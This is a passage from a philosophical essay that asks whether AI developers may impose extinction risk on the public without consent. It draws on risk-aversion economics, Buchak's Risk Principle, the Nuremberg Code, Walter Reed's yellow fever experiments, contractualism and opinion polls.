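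With a coefficient of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that they won't. With a coefficient of 2, he stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With a coefficient of 3, he stops after less than two and a half years, when the total risk is about 2%. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, he never starts, whichever coefficient he uses.

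In a second model, Jones supposes that the whole danger comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. The planner accepts any risk below these limits:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Making people infinitely rich overnight would raise the limits in the middle column to 93%, 7.1% and 2.6%. The last two barely change because a person with plenty already gains little from more. Longer lives are different, since they directly offset the danger of dying early. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a set of slides, he remarks that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years in which to enjoy what we have. (The slides put the limit at 2% or less for both higher coefficients when the benefit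 is only growth, which is lower than the working paper's figure for a coefficient of 2.)

Jones's coefficient is therefore not quite the same as Buchak's risk attitude. Someone who has no use for another television will refuse to risk her life for one, even if she likes taking risks. In Jones's table, the difference between coefficients of 2 and 3 nearly disappears once AI lengthens life. But the people in the earlier gamble value each year equally, and their limits still range from 18% to 56%. So a developer cannot settle the matter by showing that AI would bring longer lives instead of more gadgets.

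Jones asks in passing in the slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". This possibility is worrying because, if any one of several companies can build superintelligence, the company willing to accept the most risk decides for everybody. Suppose five companies would accept risks of up to 5%, 10%, 18%, 33% and 56%, and all agree that the real risk is 40%. Four will hold back, but the fifth will go ahead, and its leaders will truthfully say that they are in as much danger as everyone else.

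The risk a person would accept can depend on how much they value the reward. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson puts his "Faust parameter" at 2%. He defines this as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That bargain appeals to a theoretical computer scientist, but a nurse with little interest in those questions might put her limit close to zero without being any more cautious than he is.

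Aaronson has also estimated the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity at 2%, which is separate from the risk he would accept. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he took the geometric mean of roughly 50%, which his most worried friends might think sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. He was joking about the method's rigour, but the estimate puts him right at his own limit. Someone who shared his estimate but would accept only a 1% risk should want to stop.

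Jones's later work suggests that even self-interested people should want to spend heavily on making AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how far spending could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of national income, without counting future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it.

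Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid some small extinction risks. So it isn't enough for a developer to show that people would prefer a 4% risk to no superintelligence, because those people might also prefer to pay for a safer version, and a company that hurries takes that option away.

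### Choosing for someone whose risk attitude is unknown

A developer doesn't know the risk attitudes of most of the people he endangers. Buchak considers the same problem on a small scale. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might well use heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, because you don't know that he would take the risk. Heat would be acceptable if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

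From cases like this she draws what she calls the Risk Principle: when choosing for someone else, you should use his own risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise assume he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Someone who never leaves the house for fear of a car accident may be perfectly consistent, but she gives the worst case too much weight for her attitude to count as reasonable, so others don't have to accommodate it.

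If the most cautious reasonable attitude is to square the chance, the Risk Principle sets a limit of 18% for the gamble between 40 and 60 years. A bold developer could go ahead at a 10% risk but not at 25%. However, Buchak admits that the boundary of the reasonable is vague, and the limit depends heavily on where it falls. If it is also reasonable to raise the chance to the tenth power, which gives a 90% chance of a benefit a weight of only 35%, the limit falls to 4%.

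The developer also could not get around the principle by showing that most people would accept the gamble. Buchak contrasts the injured shoulder with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to buy it. But if most people would accept a dangerous treatment and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks the majority's view gives you no reason to use it on a stranger.

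Buchak defends this caution by asking how you would justify your choice to the person afterwards. If you used heat and he is in agony, he will ask why you didn't use ice, and "because it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. If you used ice and he still has a moderate ache, "because heat might have been agony" is a much better answer. She thinks everyone who could have been better off is owed some justification, but people who end up badly off are owed a stronger one than people who end up better off.

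Now suppose you have the same injury as your acquaintance, and the two of you must share one large pad. If you choose heat and are wrong, you can tell him that you are in agony too. That would prove you weren't using him as a test subject, but it wouldn't explain why he had to take the risk. If you explained that you like to take chances, he could reply that he doesn't.

Still, sharing the pad makes a difference, because your comfort now matters too. If you choose ice to suit him, you lose your chance of relief. A bold patient whose illness superintelligence might cure could likewise complain about a delay imposed for the sake of cautious people. Holding back also affects others, so developers are right that someone's wishes will be overridden. But the patient's complaint doesn't depend on whether the developer is bold or in danger.

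### What Buchak's critics say

Thoma thinks Buchak has not justified treating caution as the default. Buchak holds that nobody could reasonably fault you for being too cautious on his behalf, but Thoma objects that a bold person who missed a large benefit might. Buchak has since suggested another defence. A risk leaves some of a person's possible future selves better off than others, and caution is a way of being fair to the worst-off. Thoma replies that if fairness requires caution toward a stranger's future selves, it is hard to see why it would stop requiring caution once we learn that the stranger is bold.

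Other critics object to how Buchak extends the principle from one person to a whole society. She imagines people choosing social arrangements without knowing who they will turn out to be, and requires them to choose cautiously. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her method can recommend choices that every rational person would reject, and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that they should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone. These objections are serious problems for her theory of justice, but someone who accepts them could still give the acquaintance ice.

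Simon Blessenohl's objection applies to anyone who tries to respect several people's risk attitudes at once. As Cibinel (2022) explains it in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, we must sometimes choose between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. Suppose a cautious woman and a bold man are both ill, and there are two treatment plans whose results depend on a coin toss.

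| | Woman, heads | Woman, tails | Man, heads | Man, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 more years | 4 more years | 10 more years | 0 more years |
| Plan B | 11 more years | 1 more year | 5 more years | 5 more years |

If she squares the chances and he takes their square roots, both prefer plan A, because it gives her certainty and him a gamble. But plan B is sure to turn out better. If the coin lands heads, the patients get 11 and 5 years instead of 10 and 4, and if it lands tails, they get 5 and 1 instead of 4 and 0. A doctor who cares equally about both patients must either overrule them or knowingly accept a worse result. Cibinel proposes a solution that starts from the complaints each person could make.

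The conflict arises because the two patients have different fates. It disappears when a gamble will either kill everyone or benefit everyone equally. If one option then turned out better than another in every case, it would be better for each person in every case, and everyone would prefer it. So Blessenohl's dilemma does not justify ignoring cautious people when the danger and the benefits are the same for everyone. The dilemma returns when they differ between people, as in an epidemic that some survive.

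### Can a developer use his own risk attitude?

Thoma distinguishes three views about which risk attitude to use when choosing for another person. On the first, you must use that person's attitude. On the second, you must use a particular attitude, whatever theirs is. On the third, you may use any rational attitude, including your own. Only the third view would let a bold developer rely on his own willingness to take the gamble.

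The philosopher Luc Bovens comes closest to defending such a gamble. He thinks you may choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because you would feel responsible if something terrible happened. That permits a developer to be more careful than the public, but a developer who imposes a gamble needs permission to be less careful. Thoma observes, however, that if the decision-maker may choose which attitude to risk to apply, it is unclear why he may not be bolder than the people he is choosing for.

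The answer depends largely on what a risk attitude is. If you always take the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, a friend shopping for you doesn't wrong you by taking the right-hand one. If risk attitudes are habits like this, different ways of pursuing the same ends, a developer might not wrong a cautious person by taking bolder risks on her behalf. But if she values security for its own sake, the developer has deprived her of something she cares about even if the gamble succeeds. Thoma doesn't say which account is right. For a choice about whether to risk early death, the second seems much closer to how people feel, since few of us would be indifferent to learning that a doctor had secretly gambled with our life, even if we came to no harm.

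Even the permissive view assumes that the chooser is trying to serve the other person's interests. Thoma has in mind people such as a relative of an unconscious patient, a doctor or a health official. A developer who builds superintelligence to get rich or famous isn't choosing on the public's behalf. One who builds it to cure the sick has a better claim to be acting for other people, although nobody appointed him to choose for them.

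Health officials regularly make risky decisions for people with different attitudes to risk. They often measure treatments in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and choose the treatment that gives the most on average. Thoma points out that this amounts to being neutral about risk on everybody's behalf. The choice then doesn't depend on the official's own attitude to risk, though one can object that it also ignores the attitudes of cautious patients.

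Tobey Scharding proposes that a public risk is justifiable if it would be acceptable to someone with the population's average risk attitude. She argues that honouring each person's attitude separately would be unworkable. Her standard is less demanding than Buchak's because it doesn't defer to the most cautious reasonable people. But if Clatterbuck and colleagues are right that most people are at least somewhat risk averse, a bold developer would still have to be more careful than he would like.

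An AI developer might reply that somebody's attitude to risk has to prevail, so it may as well be his. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, gives this reply some mathematical support. He starts with two natural requirements: a society should be more cautious when its members are, and it should prefer one gamble to another if everyone does. He proves that a society can satisfy both only if its ranking of gambles always matches that of a single person, a result he calls unpleasant. But this gives no reason to choose the developer, since a society could also meet both requirements by adopting the ranking of a very cautious person.

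Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat's conclusion is even less helpful to a bold developer. According to Thoma, they argue that people who choose for others should at least sometimes use a single attitude to risk, which must be either neutral or cautious. Otherwise they will violate one of two plausible principles, either by rejecting something that everyone prefers or by choosing an option when another is certain to produce more welfare and share it more equally.

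A developer could argue for boldness by citing Hecht, who thinks it can be permissible to take a large risk on behalf of someone in desperate need if it might give her a minimally decent life. People in extreme poverty might benefit from superintelligence in this way. But Jonker concludes that we should be especially cautious with vulnerable people when we don't know their attitudes to risk. Hecht's argument also depends on the person lacking a decent life, and the developer would impose the same danger on billions of people who already have one.

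A developer's attitude is still relevant evidence. If we knew that he was among the most cautious reasonable people, and that he honestly thought the gamble worth taking for an ordinary share of the benefits, the rest of us would have some reason to think it acceptable for us too. Likewise, the online commenter's king would be a more reassuring taster if everyone knew he was a nervous man, because a risk-loving king's willingness to drink the vaccine wouldn't prove much.

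### How people choose for others in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people are more careful when someone else may suffer. Thoma reports that the research shows no consistent pattern, and that people are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others and sometimes bolder. We therefore can't assume that a bold developer would take fewer risks with the public's lives than he would with his own.

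Thoma also quotes a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose have relatively little to do with what they choose on others' behalf. So people who endanger others don't reliably follow those others' wishes, even when they have a view about what those wishes are. She notes that only the permissive view doesn't imply that people regularly fail in their obligations. But this is weak support for the view, because people may well be failing in them.

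In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), Ola Andersson and colleagues gave people drawn from the Danish population choices between gambles for real money. People chose much the same for others as for themselves when nobody could lose anything, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. The researchers suggest that people fear losing money less when it belongs to someone else. This is worrying when a person can gamble with other people's lives, though a developer who would die in the catastrophe has his own fear to restrain him.

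Julius Pahlke, Sebastian Strasser and Ferdinand Vieider tested something closer to the shared-risk argument in *Responsibility Effects in Decision Making Under Risk* (2015). Each decision-maker chose a gamble that determined both his own payment and an equal payment to someone else. For gains of moderate or high probability, people responsible for another person chose more cautiously than people choosing only for themselves. This gives some support to the idea that people take more care when they share a risk with others than when they face it alone.

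However, responsibility made people bolder when all the outcomes were losses, and when they had a small chance of a large gain. It seems to have exaggerated the tendencies people already had, rather than making them more careful in general. Which result applies to AI may depend on how a developer describes his situation. Responsibility might make him cautious if he thinks that humanity is doing well and will probably gain even more, but reckless if he thinks that people are already losing their lives to disease and old age, or that a rival is about to kill everyone anyway.

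These experiments involve modest sums of money, so losing does participants little harm. Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which participants might die, so we don't know whether the same patterns would hold when lives are at stake. In the shared-payment experiments, the decision-maker was responsible for one other person, while a developer is responsible for eight billion, and people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers of lives. The decision-makers also got the same payment as the people they chose for, with no extra money or fame for winning.

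Even if the cautious result carried over, it might not be enough. A bold developer who would accept a 56% risk for himself might lower his limit to 45% when he thought about other people. That would show real concern for them, but he would still be accepting more than twice the risk that a cautious person would.

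## Does sharing the risk make up for the lack of consent?

A driver who is bolder than his passengers can ask them what risks they will accept. In Häggström's taxi case, the driver asks his passengers at a rising drawbridge whether they will take a 1% risk of death to save five minutes, and they decline. Häggström points out that Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

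He mentions two other differences. Nobody knows the odds for AI the way the passengers know theirs, and the possible benefits and losses are both far larger. He thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. It seems less clear that the size of the stakes does, since a cure for cancer is worth more risk than saving five minutes. A larger benefit would give the driver a better argument for taking the risk, but he would still have to present it to his passengers.

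Suppose the driver hears his passengers refuse and jumps the canal anyway. Their complaint is that they said no, and they would have the same complaint if he were steering the car by remote control. His presence in the car rules out a few ugly motives, because he can hardly want it to end up in the canal, but it doesn't cancel their refusal.

If the driver never asks the others in the car, he might say that he was taking the same risk and assumed they wouldn't mind. That would be a good excuse if the bridge had started to rise with the car already on it and he had a second to choose between braking and accelerating. Nobody would have time to discuss it, and his own wish to survive would be a fair guide to theirs. At the barrier, however, he can easily ask, and if he doesn't, he may well suspect that they would say no.

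If the back seat is empty and nobody is in the water below, the driver faces the same 1% risk as before, but he is merely foolish. Medical ethics makes a similar distinction between endangering oneself and endangering others. *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code* (Annas, 2010) holds that a researcher's experiment needs ethical review only when other people are subjects too. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) argues that review is also needed before a self-experimenter publishes the results as research, but it agrees that a liberal society should mostly leave people alone when they endanger only themselves. Its main case is Beata Halassy, a virologist who treated her own recurrent breast cancer with viruses she had grown in her laboratory. Even her experiment put others at some risk, since live viruses can spread to people nearby.

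The driver faces the same danger in all these versions. Whether he wrongs anyone depends on who else is in the car and what they have agreed to.

### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

The Nuremberg Code seems to give researchers some credit for sharing the danger of their experiments. American judges set out its ten principles for research on human beings in 1947, when they convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them physicians, accused of murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Point 5 of the Code, which Shuster (1997) reprints in full in *Fifty Years Later*, forbids any experiment that researchers have prior reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

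This is the closest any well-known ethical code comes to the shared-risk argument, but the exception is tentative (the judges wrote "perhaps") and relaxes only the limit on danger. Point 1 still applies, and it begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must be free of force, fraud and pressure, and must understand the hazards before deciding. Point 9 lets subjects stop the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. A physician who infected himself and a group of unwilling prisoners would meet the exception but still violate the Code, because the prisoners had not consented.

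Point 1 also makes each person who "initiates, directs or engages in" an experiment personally responsible for checking that the consent is genuine, and forbids passing that duty to anyone else. If a similar rule applied to AI, an engineer could not leave that check to the chief executive.

Annas thinks the judges should have ended point 5 before the exception. He attributes the exception to the prosecution's fear that the Nazi doctors would compare themselves with American military researchers who had knowingly risked their subjects' lives, above all Major Walter Reed, who had studied yellow fever in Cuba. Leo Alexander, a psychiatrist who helped the prosecution, proposed naming Reed's experiments in the text. In his first memorandum on the subject, as Shuster quotes it, Alexander had forbidden deadly experiments and made no such exception. The prosecutors' fear was reasonable, because the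 defence lawyers did raise American research, pressing the prosecution's witnesses about malaria experiments on prisoners.

If Annas is right about the exception's origin, it never reflected much moral insight. Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, objects to it on principle, arguing that a researcher's willingness to risk his own life gives him no right to endanger anyone else's. If it did, a drunk pilot would be entitled to fly because he would die with his passengers in a crash.

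Pugh and colleagues quote Annas as saying that a researcher's participation in a life-threatening experiment "adds nothing to the ethical analysis" of whether it can be justified. That is slightly too strong. A volunteer might reasonably want to know whether the researcher would take the drug himself, because his answer would show how confident he is. But that information helps her decide only if she has a choice about taking part.

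Later rules kept the requirement of consent but generally left out the exception. The Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), a memorandum governing American research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, copies most of the Code almost word for word. It omits the exception in point 5, as Annas would have done, and adds that consent must be written and witnessed. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent. According to *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in pandemics, the drafters rejected a proposal to allow compulsory measures "in the interest of community health" because governments might abuse it. A developer who says that superintelligence will cure everyone's diseases is also appealing to community health.

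### Yellow fever in Cuba

Reed's experiments show how much sharing a risk mattered in practice. In 1900 he led a commission of four army doctors investigating how yellow fever spread. To test the theory that mosquitoes carried it, they decided to let mosquitoes that had fed on patients bite healthy people. Reed, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear agreed to be subjects, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba*. The fourth member, Aristides Agramonte, was already immune. Carroll wrote that the researchers would accept "the same risk that necessity compelled them to impose on others", as quoted by the National Museum of the United States Army. A frontier AI developer could likewise argue that it must impose a risk on others but also bears that risk itself.

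Mehra (2009), in *Politics of Participation*, gives the doctors less credit for their pledge. They made it partly to forestall criticism for using human subjects, and at first they didn't take the mosquito theory very seriously. In August, nine bites produced no illness. When Carroll let a mosquito bite him on 27 August, he did not expect to get sick, and he nearly died. A few days later Lazear infected a soldier, Private William Dean, hastily and perhaps after misleading him about the danger.

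Once both men had fallen ill, the remaining doctors agreed to stop experimenting on themselves. Lazear seems to have broken that agreement in September, though he never said how he became infected, and he died on the 25th. Reed, who had been in Washington throughout, returned in October, shocked, and decided that at 49 he was too old to risk infecting himself. The experiments on other people then resumed.

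The doctors had promised to share the danger when they thought it was small, and most of them withdrew when it turned out to be large. It would still be unfair to call them cowards, since Carroll nearly died, Lazear did die, and Reed was probably right about his age. Two doctors did share the danger with Dean, but he never got an honest account of it.

From November, Reed improved on this by using contracts in which each volunteer explicitly agreed to take part. Some survive, including one that Nicanor Fernandez, who could not read, signed with a mark. The volunteers received $100 in gold and another $100 if they fell ill, according to the library (Mehra gives $200 and $500). When four of the twelve people without immunity caught yellow fever within a week, several Spanish volunteers left. Reed remarked that they were "exercising the soundest judgment". Fourteen people fell ill during this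 series and all recovered, though three volunteers died in further experiments in 1901.

These contracts were flawed. They stated that recent immigrants were certain to catch yellow fever anyway, and anyone who deserted forfeited his pay. A developer who says superintelligence is coming whatever he does offers the public a similar reason to accept the danger. Some volunteers did believe they would catch the disease anyway. John Bullard, an American trying to start a farm in Cuba, suspected he would get it sooner or later and preferred to have it with good medical care, which he called "a cold-blooded business proposition". But Bullard could judge for himself whether he was likely to catch it, and the Spaniards who lost their nerve could go home.

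The doctors' pledge meant something because they could have stayed out of the experiment, as Reed eventually did. A developer, like everyone else, can't exempt himself from human extinction, so being exposed to it isn't a sacrifice he makes for the public.

### Asking eight billion people

Defenders of the companies can fairly object that medicine is the wrong model. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can be spared the risk of superintelligence unless everyone refrains from building it.

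Häggström accepts much of this objection, which he takes partly from Hansson, the philosopher who proposed that people exchange risks fairly. If everyone affected by a large project had a veto, one stubborn farmer could stop a railway, and most of the technology that has made people rich would never have existed. But Hansson says it is misleading to talk about informed consent when people can't veto a project, because they have no right to opt out. Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which would also affect practically everyone.

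Hansson gave other reasons in 2006 for keeping informed consent out of engineering. He argued that planners often can't say exactly who will be affected. That is a serious problem when planning a reservoir, but it hardly applies to human extinction, which would affect every living person. His more important worry is that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan, when they should be helping to make it. If a company asked someone whether it should build superintelligence next year, she might want to propose building it in twenty years, or under international control, or only for medicine, and a yes-or-no question would leave her out of that most important part of the decision.

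These are good reasons not to give each person a veto, but they don't justify letting a few companies decide. The farmer can't stop the railway alone, but the railway company still needs permission from a public body that can hear objections, change the route and make the company pay him. Häggström therefore moves from individual consent to democratic authorisation. He wants elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it, and he wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this". He adds that even a successful superintelligence would upend work and most other parts of society, so the public would have a claim to be consulted even if there were no risk of extinction.

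Democratic authorisation would be a great improvement, but the leading companies are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. An American election could not authorise a gamble with the life of a nurse in Lagos, who has no vote in it. Häggström wants binding international agreements to follow American regulation. These would help, though many governments that signed would not democratically represent their citizens.

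Majority support also does not always justify imposing a risk. If two of the passengers want to jump the bridge and the third does not, most people would think the driver should let her out first. When the risk is to all of humanity, people who vote no have no way to opt out. We normally accept losing an election partly because we may win the next one and reverse the policy, but nobody could reverse this one if it went wrong. This is a reason to require much more than a bare majority, as many countries do before they change their constitutions.

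Legislators' failure to stop a developer doesn't show that he has democratic permission, even if they know what his company is doing, because they often leave a new danger alone when they are busy, divided or badly informed. If they had debated the risk of extinction, considered slower ways of proceeding and voted to accept the companies' plans, their votes would carry authority because the public had elected them and could hold them to account. Their own exposure to the risk would add very little to that authority, and a developer shares that exposure but hasn't been elected.

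### What would people agree to?

A defender of the gamble may say that people who have not agreed to it would agree if someone explained it properly. This is hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash, because they can't ask her, any delay may kill her, and nearly everyone in her position would want the operation.

Hypothetical consent is a much less persuasive justification when one could have asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable and would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A buyer can't insist on Wednesday that he sell it for $100 on the grounds that he would have agreed two days earlier. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. At most, someone's hypothetical agreement is evidence that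 the terms might have been fair.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes fairness of this kind central to his theory of right and wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. We apply this test by comparing the objections that individuals could make to each principle. The nurse can object to a principle that lets strangers risk her life for a benefit she never asked for, and a man dying of cancer can object to one that forbids the research that might save him. The test does not depend on how many people are on each side, and it does not require anyone to have actually agreed.

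Johann Frick's version of the theory, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), is more useful to developers. He imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them, and that the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die. If we judged the vaccines by their outcomes, a child who died would have a far stronger complaint against the second than any child with a limp would have against the first. Frick thinks we should compare the children's prospects before they are vaccinated. Each child has good reason to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to avoid a guaranteed disability, so the government may choose the second vaccine.

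A developer who thought that superintelligence was a similar bargain for everyone could justify building it without asking each person. This seems to me a better argument than the shared-risk argument, and it makes no use of the developer's own exposure. The official who chooses the vaccine may be an adult whom the virus can't hurt, and his choice would be just as justified. (The online commenter's king, who takes the same dose as his subjects, would need the same justification.)

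Frick's example also makes the official's choice unusually easy to justify. Every child will die without a vaccine, all of them face the same odds, and the official gains nothing. A child who stood to lose years of expected life from the gamble, as the youngest person did in one version of Bostrom's model, would have an objection that no child in Frick's example has.

Frick adds that when a policy unfolds in stages, each step must be justifiable to each person when it is taken. Suppose a government used a lottery to choose people for lethal medical experiments, and the cures that would follow meant that the policy improved everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick thinks this is still wrong, because once the government has drawn the names, nobody could justify the experiment to the people chosen. Similarly, a developer's sensible plan in 2026 would not settle whether he may switch on the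 system in 2029. If the danger looked worse by then, or if some people turned out to be much more exposed than others, he would need a new justification.

### Is a developer's acceptance evidence of what others could accept?

Contractualism can still give the shared-risk argument some weight, because a developer's willingness to face the danger himself might be evidence that a reasonable person could accept it. But it is flawed evidence about the public, since he may stand to gain more than other people, may be bolder, and may face nearly the same danger whether or not he works on AI.

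People who find the gamble unacceptable tend not to join frontier AI companies, and some who change their minds resign, as Coxon did. Those who remain are disproportionately people who can live with the risk, so their judgment is a poor guide to whether the public could accept it.

In a report published in April 2025, Pew Research Center measured one version of this gap by surveying about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, but only 17% of the public did. The question was not about extinction, and the experts may know more, but their attitudes would have been a very poor guide to the public's.

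A better test of a developer's acceptance is whether he would accept the same gamble from someone else. Many drivers are calm at a speed that would frighten them as passengers. A leader of Anthropic who accepts a 10% risk from his own company could ask himself whether he would accept a 10% risk from xAI, with the same promised benefits and no power to intervene. If he would not, then he is accepting a risk he has some control over, and nobody is offering the public that control. Distrust of other developers led to the founding of several of these companies, which suggests that developers find the gamble hardest to accept when someone else is taking it.

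If a developer sincerely said yes, his acceptance would be worth more, because it would show that the gamble looks reasonable to an informed person who does not control it. It would still be only one person's answer, and a poor substitute for asking other people.

### What people have told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. About 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In Britain, YouGov polled more than 2,000 adults in January 2025 for Control AI, another campaign group. *Time* reported that 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Häggström, who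 cites the *Time* article, thinks a silent majority favours slowing down, at least in the West.

The American figure of 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would welcome it once it was proven safe, and those groups would give a developer very different answers. "Proven safe" also sounds hard to oppose. People who chose it may not have considered that proof might take fifty years or be impossible, or that their mother might die of a disease that an earlier system could have cured. Both sponsors wanted stricter rules, which is a reason to look for surveys by less committed organisations, though it doesn't make the results false.

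A question about acceptable odds would be more relevant but hard to write. If a pollster asks what chance of human extinction people would accept, most will compare it with zero and say none. If the pollster first says, as Bostrom might, that everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, the answers will probably be higher. People also find small probabilities hard to tell apart, so an answer of 1% may mean little more than "very low". A fair survey would describe the alternatives, including a delay, and ask the question in several ways to see whether the answers stayed the same.

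Even a perfect poll would not be consent. Respondents answer in a few seconds, usually without the understanding that the Nuremberg Code requires of a volunteer, and they have no reason to think they are authorising anything. They certainly aren't authorising it for people who weren't polled. If 90% of a sample said yes to a 5% risk, a developer would learn that his plan was popular, but if the whole world felt the same way, 800 million people would not have agreed to it.

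Polls are much better evidence against a claim of consent than for one. A developer who says that people would agree if asked is making a prediction, and a large, steady majority against him is good evidence that it is false. He can reply that they would change their minds if they knew what he knows. Perhaps they would, but then he should be eager to tell them and ask again. Before surveys like these appeared, he could compare himself to the driver who had not asked, but if he reads them and carries on as before, he is closer to the driver who asked and ignored the answer.
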